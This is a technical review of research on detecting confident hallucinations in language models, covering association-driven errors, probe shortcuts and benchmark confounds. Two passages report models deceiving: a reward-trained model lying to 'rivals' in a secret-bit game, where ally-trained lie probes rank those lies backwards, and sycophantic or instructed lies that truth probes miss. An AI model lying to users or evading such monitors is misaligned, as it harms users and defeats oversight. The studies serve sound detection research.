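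The financial errors have other causes. Richard Wang classified the confident wrong answers on FinQA by comparing the model's reasoning with the reference calculation. In 38% to 53% of them, the model used all the right figures but applied a wrong operation or made an arithmetic error. In another 27% to 38%, it left out at least one required figure, for example by reading the wrong year. The classification provides no evidence that strong associations caused these mistakes, though they might have caused some.

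How a model produces its answer can also increase repetition. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning, with the same weights in both modes. Each model answered every question eight times. For questions with at least two wrong answers, he calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide:

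C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question, and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If all eight answers are wrong, with six giving one number and two giving another, C is (30 + 2)/56, or 0.57.

Reasoning raised the average in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Althoubi also compared only the problems that the model had answered wrongly at least twice both with and without reasoning, because the model makes fewer errors when it reasons and the difference might have come from comparing different problems. The average still rose in all nine combinations with enough problems to compare.

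The model has the same weights, including any stored associations, whether it reasons first or answers directly, so the training data cannot explain the difference between the two modes. Reasoning might make the model rely more on an association it already has, or the model might repeat the same mistaken step each time it reasons. A repeated error is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut when the model reasons first than when it answers directly.

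## Confident errors tied to co-occurring names or unused knowledge

Agreement between samples does not show what caused an error, so Wang and colleagues tried to measure the association itself. Besides their surname experiments, they tested four existing models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct) on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and estimated how strongly each question was associated with the model's answer.

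### Measuring association by shared articles

Each model answered every question ten times, and the most common answer counted as its answer. A language model then extracted the entities, such as people, organizations, places and dates, from the question and the answer. Wang and colleagues looked up which Wikipedia articles mention these entities and calculated the Jaccard similarity:

J = |Q ∩ A| / |Q ∪ A|

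Here Q is the set of articles that mention the question's entities, and A is the set of articles that mention the answer's entities. J is the number of articles in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, if 5,000 articles mention a profession, 3,000 mention an organization and 582 mention both, J is 582/7,418, or 0.0785.

The same value appears in the paper's own example. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

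| Answer | Overlap with "computer scientist" | Overlap with "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| ACM (false) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (correct) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

The false answer overlaps with her profession about eight times as much as the correct one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the association between computer scientists and the ACM. They also think the model was very likely trained on the correct fact, and cite her Wikipedia page. In this example, they don't test whether the model could recall that fact if prompted another way.

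The overlaps with her name are tiny partly because J cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by that of the larger. If ten articles mention a person and 5,000 mention an organization, J is at most 0.002, even if all ten articles mention both. J therefore depends on how similar two entities are in popularity as well as on how closely they are associated. It also depends on which of the question's entities are counted, since the ACM's overlap with "computer scientist" is about 130 times its overlap with Adve's name.

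### Detection weakens as overlap rises

Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five buckets by overlap. In buckets with more overlap, the models rated their own confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and more of the ten runs gave the same answer.

The paper also evaluates perplexity, two entropy measures, the attention score and linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. All of them got worse as overlap rose, and most were barely above chance in the bucket with the most overlap. The paper gives these results only as curves, as it does for the surname experiments.

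Wang and colleagues used the two larger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, through an online interface, so they could measure only stated confidence and agreement between runs. Those results suggest that large models also become more confident when the association is strong. The claim that these errors are undetectable at any scale is still untested for probes on models of that size.

J compares the question with whatever the model answered, and correct answers often overlap heavily with their questions, so a high overlap doesn't mean that the association is misleading. The averages may include correct answers, since their description doesn't restrict them to false ones. Confidence could therefore rise with overlap because more of the answers in the high-overlap buckets are correct.

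The detection result is less open to this objection. AUROC compares false answers with correct ones in the same bucket, so a change in the share of correct answers does not by itself change it. But the buckets may differ in other ways, such as how many of their questions ask for dates. The extraction step treats dates and numbers as entities, and a date such as October 2010 appears in many unrelated articles, so it overlaps little with any one name. A model that doesn't know a date may spread its guesses over many possible dates, which makes its errors easy to detect. If the low-overlap buckets contain many such questions, detection would be better there even if misleading associations played no part.

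A more direct test would compare the false answer's overlap to that of the correct answer, as in the Adve example. If misleading associations cause the failure, detectors should do worst on errors where the false answer has the larger overlap. Wang and colleagues make this comparison for only one question, so their study shows that detection weakens where associations are strong, but not that the associations cause the errors.

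### Errors on questions the model can answer

Two studies tested whether models make confident errors even when they can give the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, February 2025) measured how certain models were when they made such errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025) extended the work to more kinds of prompt and to probes.

Both studies start by checking what the model knows. The model sees three example questions with answers, then answers the test question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer only if all six attempts match the reference answer exactly. In the October study, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all six attempts right on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and all six wrong on about 30%. On Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, they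 got all six right on 31% to 35% of questions and all six wrong on 60% to 64%. Fewer than 6% of the questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

The researchers then asked the model the known questions again, with a different introduction and one example instead of three. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob need only a passing grade on a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The October study added ordinary requests for help and explicit instructions to be accurate.

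With these introductions, the models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Instructions to be truthful did not prevent these errors. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. The change of prompt caused the errors, since the model and the question stayed the same, but that does not explain why the model gave one particular wrong answer.

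The six-attempt test also can't distinguish a stored fact from a lucky shortcut. A model that calls every chemist named Ivanov Russian would pass the test for all the Ivanovs who are Russian. To check that their test identifies real knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it answers. They calculated the average activation for correct answers, F, and for false ones, H, and added a multiple of the difference to the current activation E:

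E′ = E + α(F − H)

The constant α sets the strength of the change, which the researchers applied to the 48 attention heads that best separated correct from false answers. Steering adds no facts about the question, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. This supports the distinction between the two groups, although steering left most errors in both uncorrected.

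### How certain these errors are

Both studies measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure minimizes the number of certain false answers plus uncertain correct ones, using equal numbers of false and correct answers. This favors a threshold that counts few false answers as certain. Even so, 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions counted as certain in the February study, and 9% to 43% in the October one.

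The threshold for calling an answer "certain" can be low. For Mistral-7B, one threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and the February paper's examples include an answer with a probability of 0.31. Tan and colleagues' requirement that all fifteen samples agree with the greedy answer is usually stricter. But instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, were much more confident. About 20% of Mistral-Instruct's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, while about 20% of the base model's errors reached 0.5.

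These errors are a small share of all the errors in the October data. Of the 15,493 TriviaQA questions classed as known, Mistral got about 765 wrong with the ordinary prompts. About 135 of those errors (17.6%) were certain by first-token probability. Mistral also failed all six attempts on another 7,650 questions. If it still got all of those wrong, certain errors on known questions would make up about 1.6% of all its errors. The same calculation gives 1.7% for Natural Questions.

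That estimate depends on the strict definition of knowledge. A model that answered "Chicago" all six times would count as not knowing Obama's birthplace, even if it could name Honolulu when asked differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser test. It rewords each question 30 times, varies the instructions and the randomness of the output, and treats the knowledge as accessible if the model gives the right answer even once.

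The looser test counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model with a 2% chance of guessing correctly on each wording would succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts about 45% of the time. For the errors that rewording could correct, the median share of wordings that produced the right answer was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. Simhi and colleagues' test therefore probably underestimates what a model knows, while Kim and colleagues' test probably overestimates it.

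### Whether associations cause the certain errors

Some of the errors in the February study seem to come from a close association between the wrong name and the work in the question. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, Mistral-Instruct switched from Scholastic to J. K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. When asked who wrote the song "The Climb", Llama switched from a songwriter's name to Miley Cyrus, who sang it.

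Some of the study's other examples may not be errors. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", and the study lists "species richness" as a hallucination, although that is the standard term for this number. The study also lists Molly Parker as a false answer for the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, but she played that role in the 2018 remake. A model should be confident in such answers, and a good detector should accept them.

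The researchers took some precautions against this problem. In February, filters for synonyms and similar wordings removed 10% to 45% of the candidate errors. In October, they manually checked 40 errors and found only one that was essentially correct. Neither precaution would necessarily catch an ambiguous question with two different right answers.

Simhi and colleagues also argue that confident errors are not just noise, because the same ones recur under different prompts. For Mistral on TriviaQA, confident errors under the child and Alice-and-Bob prompts had an overlap of 28%, compared with 5% for random groups of errors of the same size. But the overlap for the least certain errors was 23%. Most of the excess over chance therefore seems to come from a question's tendency to produce similar certainty under both prompts, rather than from anything specific to confident errors.

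The October study found much less overlap between models, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.09 to 0.16 between their errors on questions that both models in a pair knew. If associations common in web text caused most of these errors, models trained on similar text should share more of them. But the comparison also includes uncertain errors, so shared associations could still cause the confident ones. Neither study measured how often the false answers occur with the questions' subjects in training text.

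### Probes do better on these errors

The February study tested only detectors that use the output, such as token probability and the variety of sampled answers. These detectors are bound to miss many of the errors, because researchers selected errors that the model made with certainty. The October study also tested logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at the 15th layer. It measured the share of confident errors that each method caught on questions whose answers the model knew.

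Methods based on certainty caught a much smaller share of these confident errors than of errors in general, and methods based on prompting did worst. For linear probes, Simhi and colleagues report "only a minor gap" between the two. Raising the share of confident errors in the probe's training data to 65% gave the best results, 1% to 5% above existing methods.

This differs from the SimpleQA result, where linear probes weakened as associations got stronger. The difference may be because the models in the October study could reliably produce the right answer under another prompt. Their hidden states may therefore have contained evidence against the wrong answer, which a model lacks when it is asked about an Ivanov it doesn't know.

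The design also prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognizing obscure subjects, because both the correct and the false answers concern questions that the model can answer correctly. But the researchers produced these errors by changing the prompt, and the probe may detect some other effect of that change. It is unlikely to rely on the exact wording, because probes trained on one kind of prompt lost less than 5% when tested on another. Still, an error that occurs under every prompt, such as "Chicago", might be harder to detect.

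Kim and colleagues studied errors that no rewording corrected, which they call "confabulations", though in the semantic entropy paper that word means answers that change from one sample to the next. They tested 14 hallucination detection methods on two models. The methods struggled to detect these errors, but signals from the models' internal states were more informative than signals from the output.

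### When a familiar fact outweighs the deciding one

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether a model knows the facts a question requires by asking for them separately. Its ScientistQA dataset contains 2,925 questions. Each has a paragraph describing a person in terms that broadly fit two similar scientists, then adding a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose the scientist who fits the whole description, without web search.

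For example, a model might be asked whether a description refers to Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The description says that the physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity. This excludes Einstein, but the model may choose him anyway because "special relativity" is strongly associated with him.

Hu and colleagues also ask the model directly about the facts it needs to choose the right scientist. They call these questions "probes", but they are ordinary questions, not classifiers on hidden states. If the model answers them correctly and still chooses the wrong scientist, it has failed to use a fact it can recall.

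Eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, got 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions wrong when given only the scientists' names, compared with 50% for random choice. The models made many of these errors despite answering the direct questions correctly. Missing facts therefore can't explain all the errors, but a model may also fail because it mishandles a negation or loses track of a long description.

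A second dataset of 500 questions tests everyday choices that require no obscure facts. In a similar example from the paper, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The car has to be there, but many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances usually go with walking. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

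Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a model of two competing paths from a cue in the prompt to an answer. The shortcut path s leads to the wrong answer and the path c to the correct one. Under their assumptions,

P(wrong) / P(correct) ≳ (πₛ / π_c) · (qₛ / q_c)

where π is how often each path occurs in the training text and q is the probability that the path gives its own answer. If the shortcut is four times as common and both paths are equally reliable, the model gives the wrong answer about 80% of the time.

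The theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two paths. Under that assumption, the words "did not" in the Einstein example would have no influence, and the answer would depend on frequency. Hu and colleagues present this as a special case that applies when the two cues have rarely occurred together in training. The theorem cannot show that the observed errors are examples of this case.

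Tong and colleagues allow the question to matter. In their version, the odds of the correct answer are proportional to the ratio of the two frequencies multiplied by a second ratio, which compares how closely the question is associated with each path in the training text:

P(correct) / P(wrong) ∝ (π_c / πₛ) · (P(question | c) / P(question | s))

Suppose again that the shortcut is four times as common, but the question fits the correct path ten times better. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the odds of a correct answer are ¼ × 10 = 2.5, so the model answers correctly about 71% of the time. A strong association therefore causes an error only if it outweighs the other evidence in the question.

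### Removing the misleading cue

Tong and colleagues tested this account on ScientistQA by neutralizing one keyword at a time, such as an award or a field of study. They replaced the keyword's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, with an average embedding. They then measured the change in the model's preference,

m = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of a scientist's name. Neutralizing a keyword changed m by an average of 0.45 in questions the model had answered wrongly and 0.50 in those it had answered correctly.

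They also asked the model to describe each scientist in a pair and counted how often it mentioned an attribute the two share. The difference between the scientists averaged 0.34 for wrong answers and 0.32 for correct ones. By both measures, associations were about equally strong for right and wrong answers, so a detector that measured only association strength could not separate the two.

Two keywords favored opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% of pairs for correct ones. This fits the idea that errors come from competition between associations, although the difference is modest.

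Tong and colleagues changed only the keyword in the question, so their test is causal evidence that the keyword influences the choice. It doesn't show that the keyword gained this influence through frequent exposure in training, and removing a keyword also removes legitimate information. Their experiment with invented people gives evidence about exposure, but they measured shifts in preference rather than wrong answers. Together, the experiments make association a plausible cause of the natural errors, but they don't trace any of those errors to the training text.

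Their detector uses the same intervention: it finds the keyword that most influences the choice between the two answers, removes it, and has the model answer again. If a misleading keyword caused a wrong answer, the correct answer often gains support. If the original answer was correct, removing the keyword tends to leave neither answer clearly favored. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on ScientistQA questions for which the model had the relevant knowledge. However, ScientistQA supplies both candidate answers, and someone asking for a chemist's birthplace usually can't supply a second one.

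Tong and colleagues don't expect one detector to work for every error. They distinguish four kinds and suggest a different approach for each cause:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Suggested detector |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model lacks the fact | Checking against outside evidence |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false fact | Checking against outside evidence |
| Context distraction | A cue in the question outweighs a fact the model knows | Removing keywords |
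| Unstable inference | The model does not settle on one answer | Measuring uncertainty |

The error about Ivanov the chemist comes from both missing knowledge and a misleading surname. Removing the surname might stop the model from answering "Russia", but it would not make the model answer "Toronto", because the model never learned that fact. The model would probably become undecided, which the keyword detector treats as a sign of a correct answer.

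## Tests of whether the probe itself has learned a shortcut

Two correlations can make a probe miss a false answer. The first is in the language model's training data, where people with surnames like Ivanov mostly come from Russia. This correlation causes the model's wrong answer. The second is in the probe's own training data. If most of the false answers in that data are about obscure people, a probe can score well by detecting obscurity. It will then classify a false answer about someone famous as true.

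If a probe has learned a shortcut, a developer may be able to fix it by training the probe on better examples, provided the hidden states contain information about truth. Better examples can't supply a fact the language model never learned. Several audits have looked for shortcuts by checking whether a cruder cue scores as well as the probe or whether the probe works on other data. Most of these audits don't sort errors by cause, so they mainly show how far to trust a probe's overall score.

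### Two labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to demonstrate the problem. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

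Suppose a developer trains a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies. The true bit equals the prescribed answer in every example, so a probe for either label would get the same training data and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". More conversations with allies would not separate the two labels. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

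A small calculation shows how such a probe can go wrong. Let t be the true bit and a the prescribed answer, each coded as +1 or −1, and suppose the hidden state has two entries, h = (t, 2a). With allies a = t, so every training example is t·(1, 2). Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights then chooses weights in the same proportion, w = c·(1, 2) for some positive c. With rivals a = −t, and the score is

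w·h = c·(t − 4t) = −3c·t

The probe ranks every rival conversation backwards, although the true bit is one of the two entries it reads. If the entry for the true bit had been larger, the same training would have produced a correct ranking. Accuracy on allies is perfect in both cases, so the developer can't use it to detect the problem.

Jayabahu found the same effect in real models. After reward training, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals in every test. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the true bit with rivals, while a probe trained on both groups scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped, but the true bit was clearly still readable. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be finding a copy of it. In a test on a Llama model, two probes each classified every held-out ally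 conversation correctly, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

In data on factual errors, two labels rarely agree in every case, but strong partial agreement creates a similar risk. In Cheang and colleagues' data, for example, a person's popularity alone predicted unassociated errors almost as well as a probe did. A probe for falsehood and a probe for obscurity should give different results only on correct answers about obscure people and false answers about famous ones, and ordinary training sets contain few of either.

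### Guessing from the type of task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a shortcut of this kind in RAGTruth, a widely used set of labeled model answers. The model is given source material and uses it to answer questions, summarize, or write text from structured data. A hallucination here is a claim that conflicts with the source or goes beyond it, unlike the misremembered facts in the earlier sections.

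Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that ignores the answer completely. It flags everything from the data-to-text task and nothing from the other two. They compared it with published detectors on Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.704 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scored by token | 0.733 |
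| ReDeEP, scored by chunk of text | 0.746 |

ReDeEP, a more elaborate method, compares how much the model attends to the source with how much its feed-forward layers change the result. It beat the rule by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The rule works because hallucinations are much more common in one task. The paper's precision figures imply about 150 test answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers and 27 of the 224 others. For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC is

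½·(1 + 123/226 − 27/224) = 0.712

A probe could easily learn the same rule. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a structured data format, and a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state identified that task with an AUROC of 1.0.

Testing each task separately removes the shortcut. ReDeEP then scored 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. Plain logistic regression on the hidden states scored higher on each task, at 0.66, 0.69 and 0.64, but lower than the 0.80 it scored on the three tasks together. The hidden states therefore contain some information about hallucinations, though less than one would infer from the combined score.

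The detectors also failed on new data. After training on RAGTruth, logistic regression scored 0.51 on SQuAD and SAPLMA scored 0.55. ReDeEP, with its settings tuned on RAGTruth, scored 0.52. Logistic regression trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56. This last result is weaker evidence of poor transfer, because these probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task they were trained on. They used the layer that worked best for all three tasks combined, which may have been the best layer for recognizing the task.

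### Benchmarks with the answer in the prompt

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 22 detection methods, 12 models and six benchmarks. Only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all 22 methods, while the other models were tested with a handful of them on two benchmarks.

According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, four of the six benchmarks put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by using differences in wording. As a control, they measured how similar the hallucinated answer's wording is to that of the reference answer, without using hidden states.

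They also built a supervised probe. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each of four layers in the upper part of the model, then feeds the differences between layers to a logistic regression. They named it DRIFT, but an unrelated detector from January 2026 has the same name, so it is called the layer-difference probe here. Their version of SAPLMA is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network.

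| Benchmark | Text similarity | SAPLMA | Layer-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The control scores almost perfectly on HaluEval and does well on the legal questions, but it uses the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have. Its high scores show that true and false answers are worded differently, but a particular probe may not rely on that difference. SAPLMA, for example, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. There is more direct evidence that the layer-difference probe relies on it, because that probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

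The two supervised probes, SAPLMA and the layer-difference probe, scored highest on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Averaged over the 12 models, both scored 0.88 on HaluBench, while on TruthfulQA SAPLMA scored 0.71 and the layer-difference probe 0.67. A method that compares ten sampled answers scored only 0.56 and 0.54. Joining the hidden states of several upper layers worked as well as taking their differences, so the useful information seems to come from the depth of the layers. On HaluBench, a probe one fifth of the way through Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.74, and one at 85% of the depth scored 0.90.

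These results support supervised probes, with some reservations. The text control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may account for part of the 0.91. On TruthfulQA, the layer-difference probe beat the control by 0.04, less than the 0.05 margin Hussain and Kantarcioglu require. Two other methods that learn from labels, HaMI and PRISM, also scored well above chance on HaluBench, at 0.87 and 0.80.

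The preprint's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives the layer-difference probe's MedHallu score as 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. It claims that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The near-chance RAGTruth scores may have another explanation. Human annotators labeled that dataset's answers before Llama-3.3-70B existed, so the preprint probably tested its probes on answers that other models had written. Dubanowska and colleagues' probes, which scored 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, used the hidden states of a model that wrote some of the dataset's answers.

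### Changing the wording

Another way to test a probe is to change the wording of statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements from four datasets and added typos or stray punctuation, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of "Much to learn, you still have." They trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on the same version. A low score therefore means that the hidden states for the altered text separate true from false less clearly, not that the probe has only seen ordinary sentences.

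Haller and colleagues used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the text was to the model. They checked this measure on a model whose training data is public, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often the statements' phrases occurred in that data.

On Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True) all scored at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B, but all three got worse as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in all four datasets and in every model family, though it was very small for Gemma-3-4B and largest for Llama-3.1-70B, the biggest model. The paper gives the slope for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, as −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Limiting the test to questions the model could answer correctly raised the scores but didn't flatten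 the decline.

The decline could mean that the hidden states encode truth less clearly in unfamiliar text. Typos also make a sentence harder to understand, which may account for part of the decline. The probes may also rely on how closely the words of a statement are associated, as Marks and Tegmark warned, and a few typos could hide that association.

The neural network scored as well on Haller and colleagues' negated statements as on the originals. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained on plain sentences fail on negated ones, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in those probes, not in the hidden states. The equal scores do not rule out a probe that measures only association, because every statement in the negated version is negated. Such a probe could still succeed by reversing its rule, treating close association as a sign that a statement is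 false. Mixing plain and negated statements, as Marks and Tegmark did, is a stricter test.

Unfamiliar wording cannot explain why probes miss association errors, because the model writes those answers itself, usually in words to which it assigns high probability. The study suggests that probes with high scores on tidy test sentences may not do as well on users' messier writing.

### Detectors that transfer

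The detector *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did much better on new datasets. It is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every token in the question, and optionally the answer, at one middle layer. It has several million parameters, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on the same model. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained it on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others, using the same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B throughout. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when it read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer.

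These four datasets are more alike than the three RAGTruth tasks are. The model answers from memory in all four, and three of them use short open questions. A transfer test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works on one dataset but fails on the other. If most false answers in all four datasets concern things the model knows little about, a probe that detects unfamiliarity will transfer well among them.

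Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector scored 0.87 on TriviaQA from the question alone, before the model had written anything, and 0.94 with the answer. This suggests that a large part of what it measures is already present before the model answers. They describe it as detecting uncertainty, and state that it cannot detect systematic errors caused by incorrect training data. Tan and colleagues found that the performance of probes drops more out of domain on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, which fits this account.

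The layer-difference probe transferred poorly in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests. When trained on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 there but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. It scored 0.31 on HaluBench, well below chance, when trained on RAGTruth. Their benchmarks mix errors about supplied documents with errors of memory, so a cue that helps detect one kind could easily lead to wrong predictions on the other.

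### Truth directions of different scope

A probe may find a narrow signal before a general one, so poor transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a general signal for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. A logistic regression trained on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states for any one kind worked well on the other four.

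The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on the second kind scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of ordinary statement. This resembles the reversal in Jayabahu's game, since the instruction to be dishonest swaps the labels on true and false statements.

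Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. So there is a direction that separates true from false in every domain, even though training on one domain doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues then removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. These were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. The same model evidently has both general and domain-specific directions, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether probes transfer between domains.

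To predict how well a probe transfers, they compared the weights of two probes, w₁ and w₂, with a version of cosine similarity that takes into account how the test data vary:

s = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test set. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe separates that data almost perfectly, a first probe with closely correlated scores must separate it well too. The measure can't predict how a probe will do on a kind of error for which nobody has data.

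The joint probe's success also depends on training examples of every kind of lie. Another language model wrote most of the true and false statements, and none of the domains consists of errors caused by a strong association. A general direction might detect such errors or miss them, as the single-domain probes missed the lies told to please a user.

### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can avoid every shortcut above and still add little if the model's output already contains the same information. To measure what a probe adds, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong baseline from information outside the hidden states: the text and format of the answer, the prompt, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. They then added the score from a logistic regression on the hidden states and recorded how much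 the AUROC improved.

The model did two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, it read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply the identifier. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions. The last column below is calculated from the others, by dividing the gain by the difference between the baseline and a perfect score of 1.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of gap closed |
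|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

On the recall task, hidden states alone scored above 0.9, but adding them to the baseline improved its score by 0.004 at most. Presenting the identifiers to Qwen in another way raised its gain to 0.0043. The multiple-choice gains were about ten times as large, but the baseline left much less room for improvement on the recall task. As a fraction of the room available on each task, the gains were nearly the same.

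The recall baseline is unusually strong because the same invented identifiers can occur in both the training and the test data, which may not be true elsewhere. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The task also counts an answer as an error only if it includes an identifier that doesn't exist. A real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as correct, although a strong association would be likely to produce that kind of mistake.

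The gain from hidden states depends on the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline, the hidden states added more, although the combined detector did worse overall. A developer who can't sample each answer several times would therefore gain more from a probe than the table shows. The gain might also be larger for confident errors. Richard Wang's probe clearly outperformed the output signals on such errors in FinQA, but Li and colleagues did not analyze them separately.

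### Detecting a fault without predicting the outcome

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a probe that almost perfectly detects what it was trained to detect but doesn't identify which answers are wrong. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. The model then continued from the altered working. They tested four models, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

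A linear probe told altered working apart from unaltered working with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five cases. It also detected alterations in separate tests on held-out problems and on a held-out type of error. Signals from the model's output, such as entropy and token probability, had AUROCs of no more than 0.70 in the comparisons Goel and colleagues report.

Goel and colleagues then considered only the altered problems. The model gave a wrong final answer to some and recovered to give the right answer to others, but the probe's scores separated these two outcomes hardly better than chance. If the model recovered in 100 of 200 altered problems, for instance, the probe would flag nearly all 200 and would not help identify the 100 wrong final answers.

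If altered working had always led to a wrong answer, the two labels would have matched and the same probe would have seemed excellent at detecting false answers. But Goel and colleagues trained it to recognize altered working, so its failure to predict whether the final answer was correct doesn't show that the hidden states lack that information. A fairer test would be to train a probe on the altered problems alone, with the correctness of the final answer as its label.

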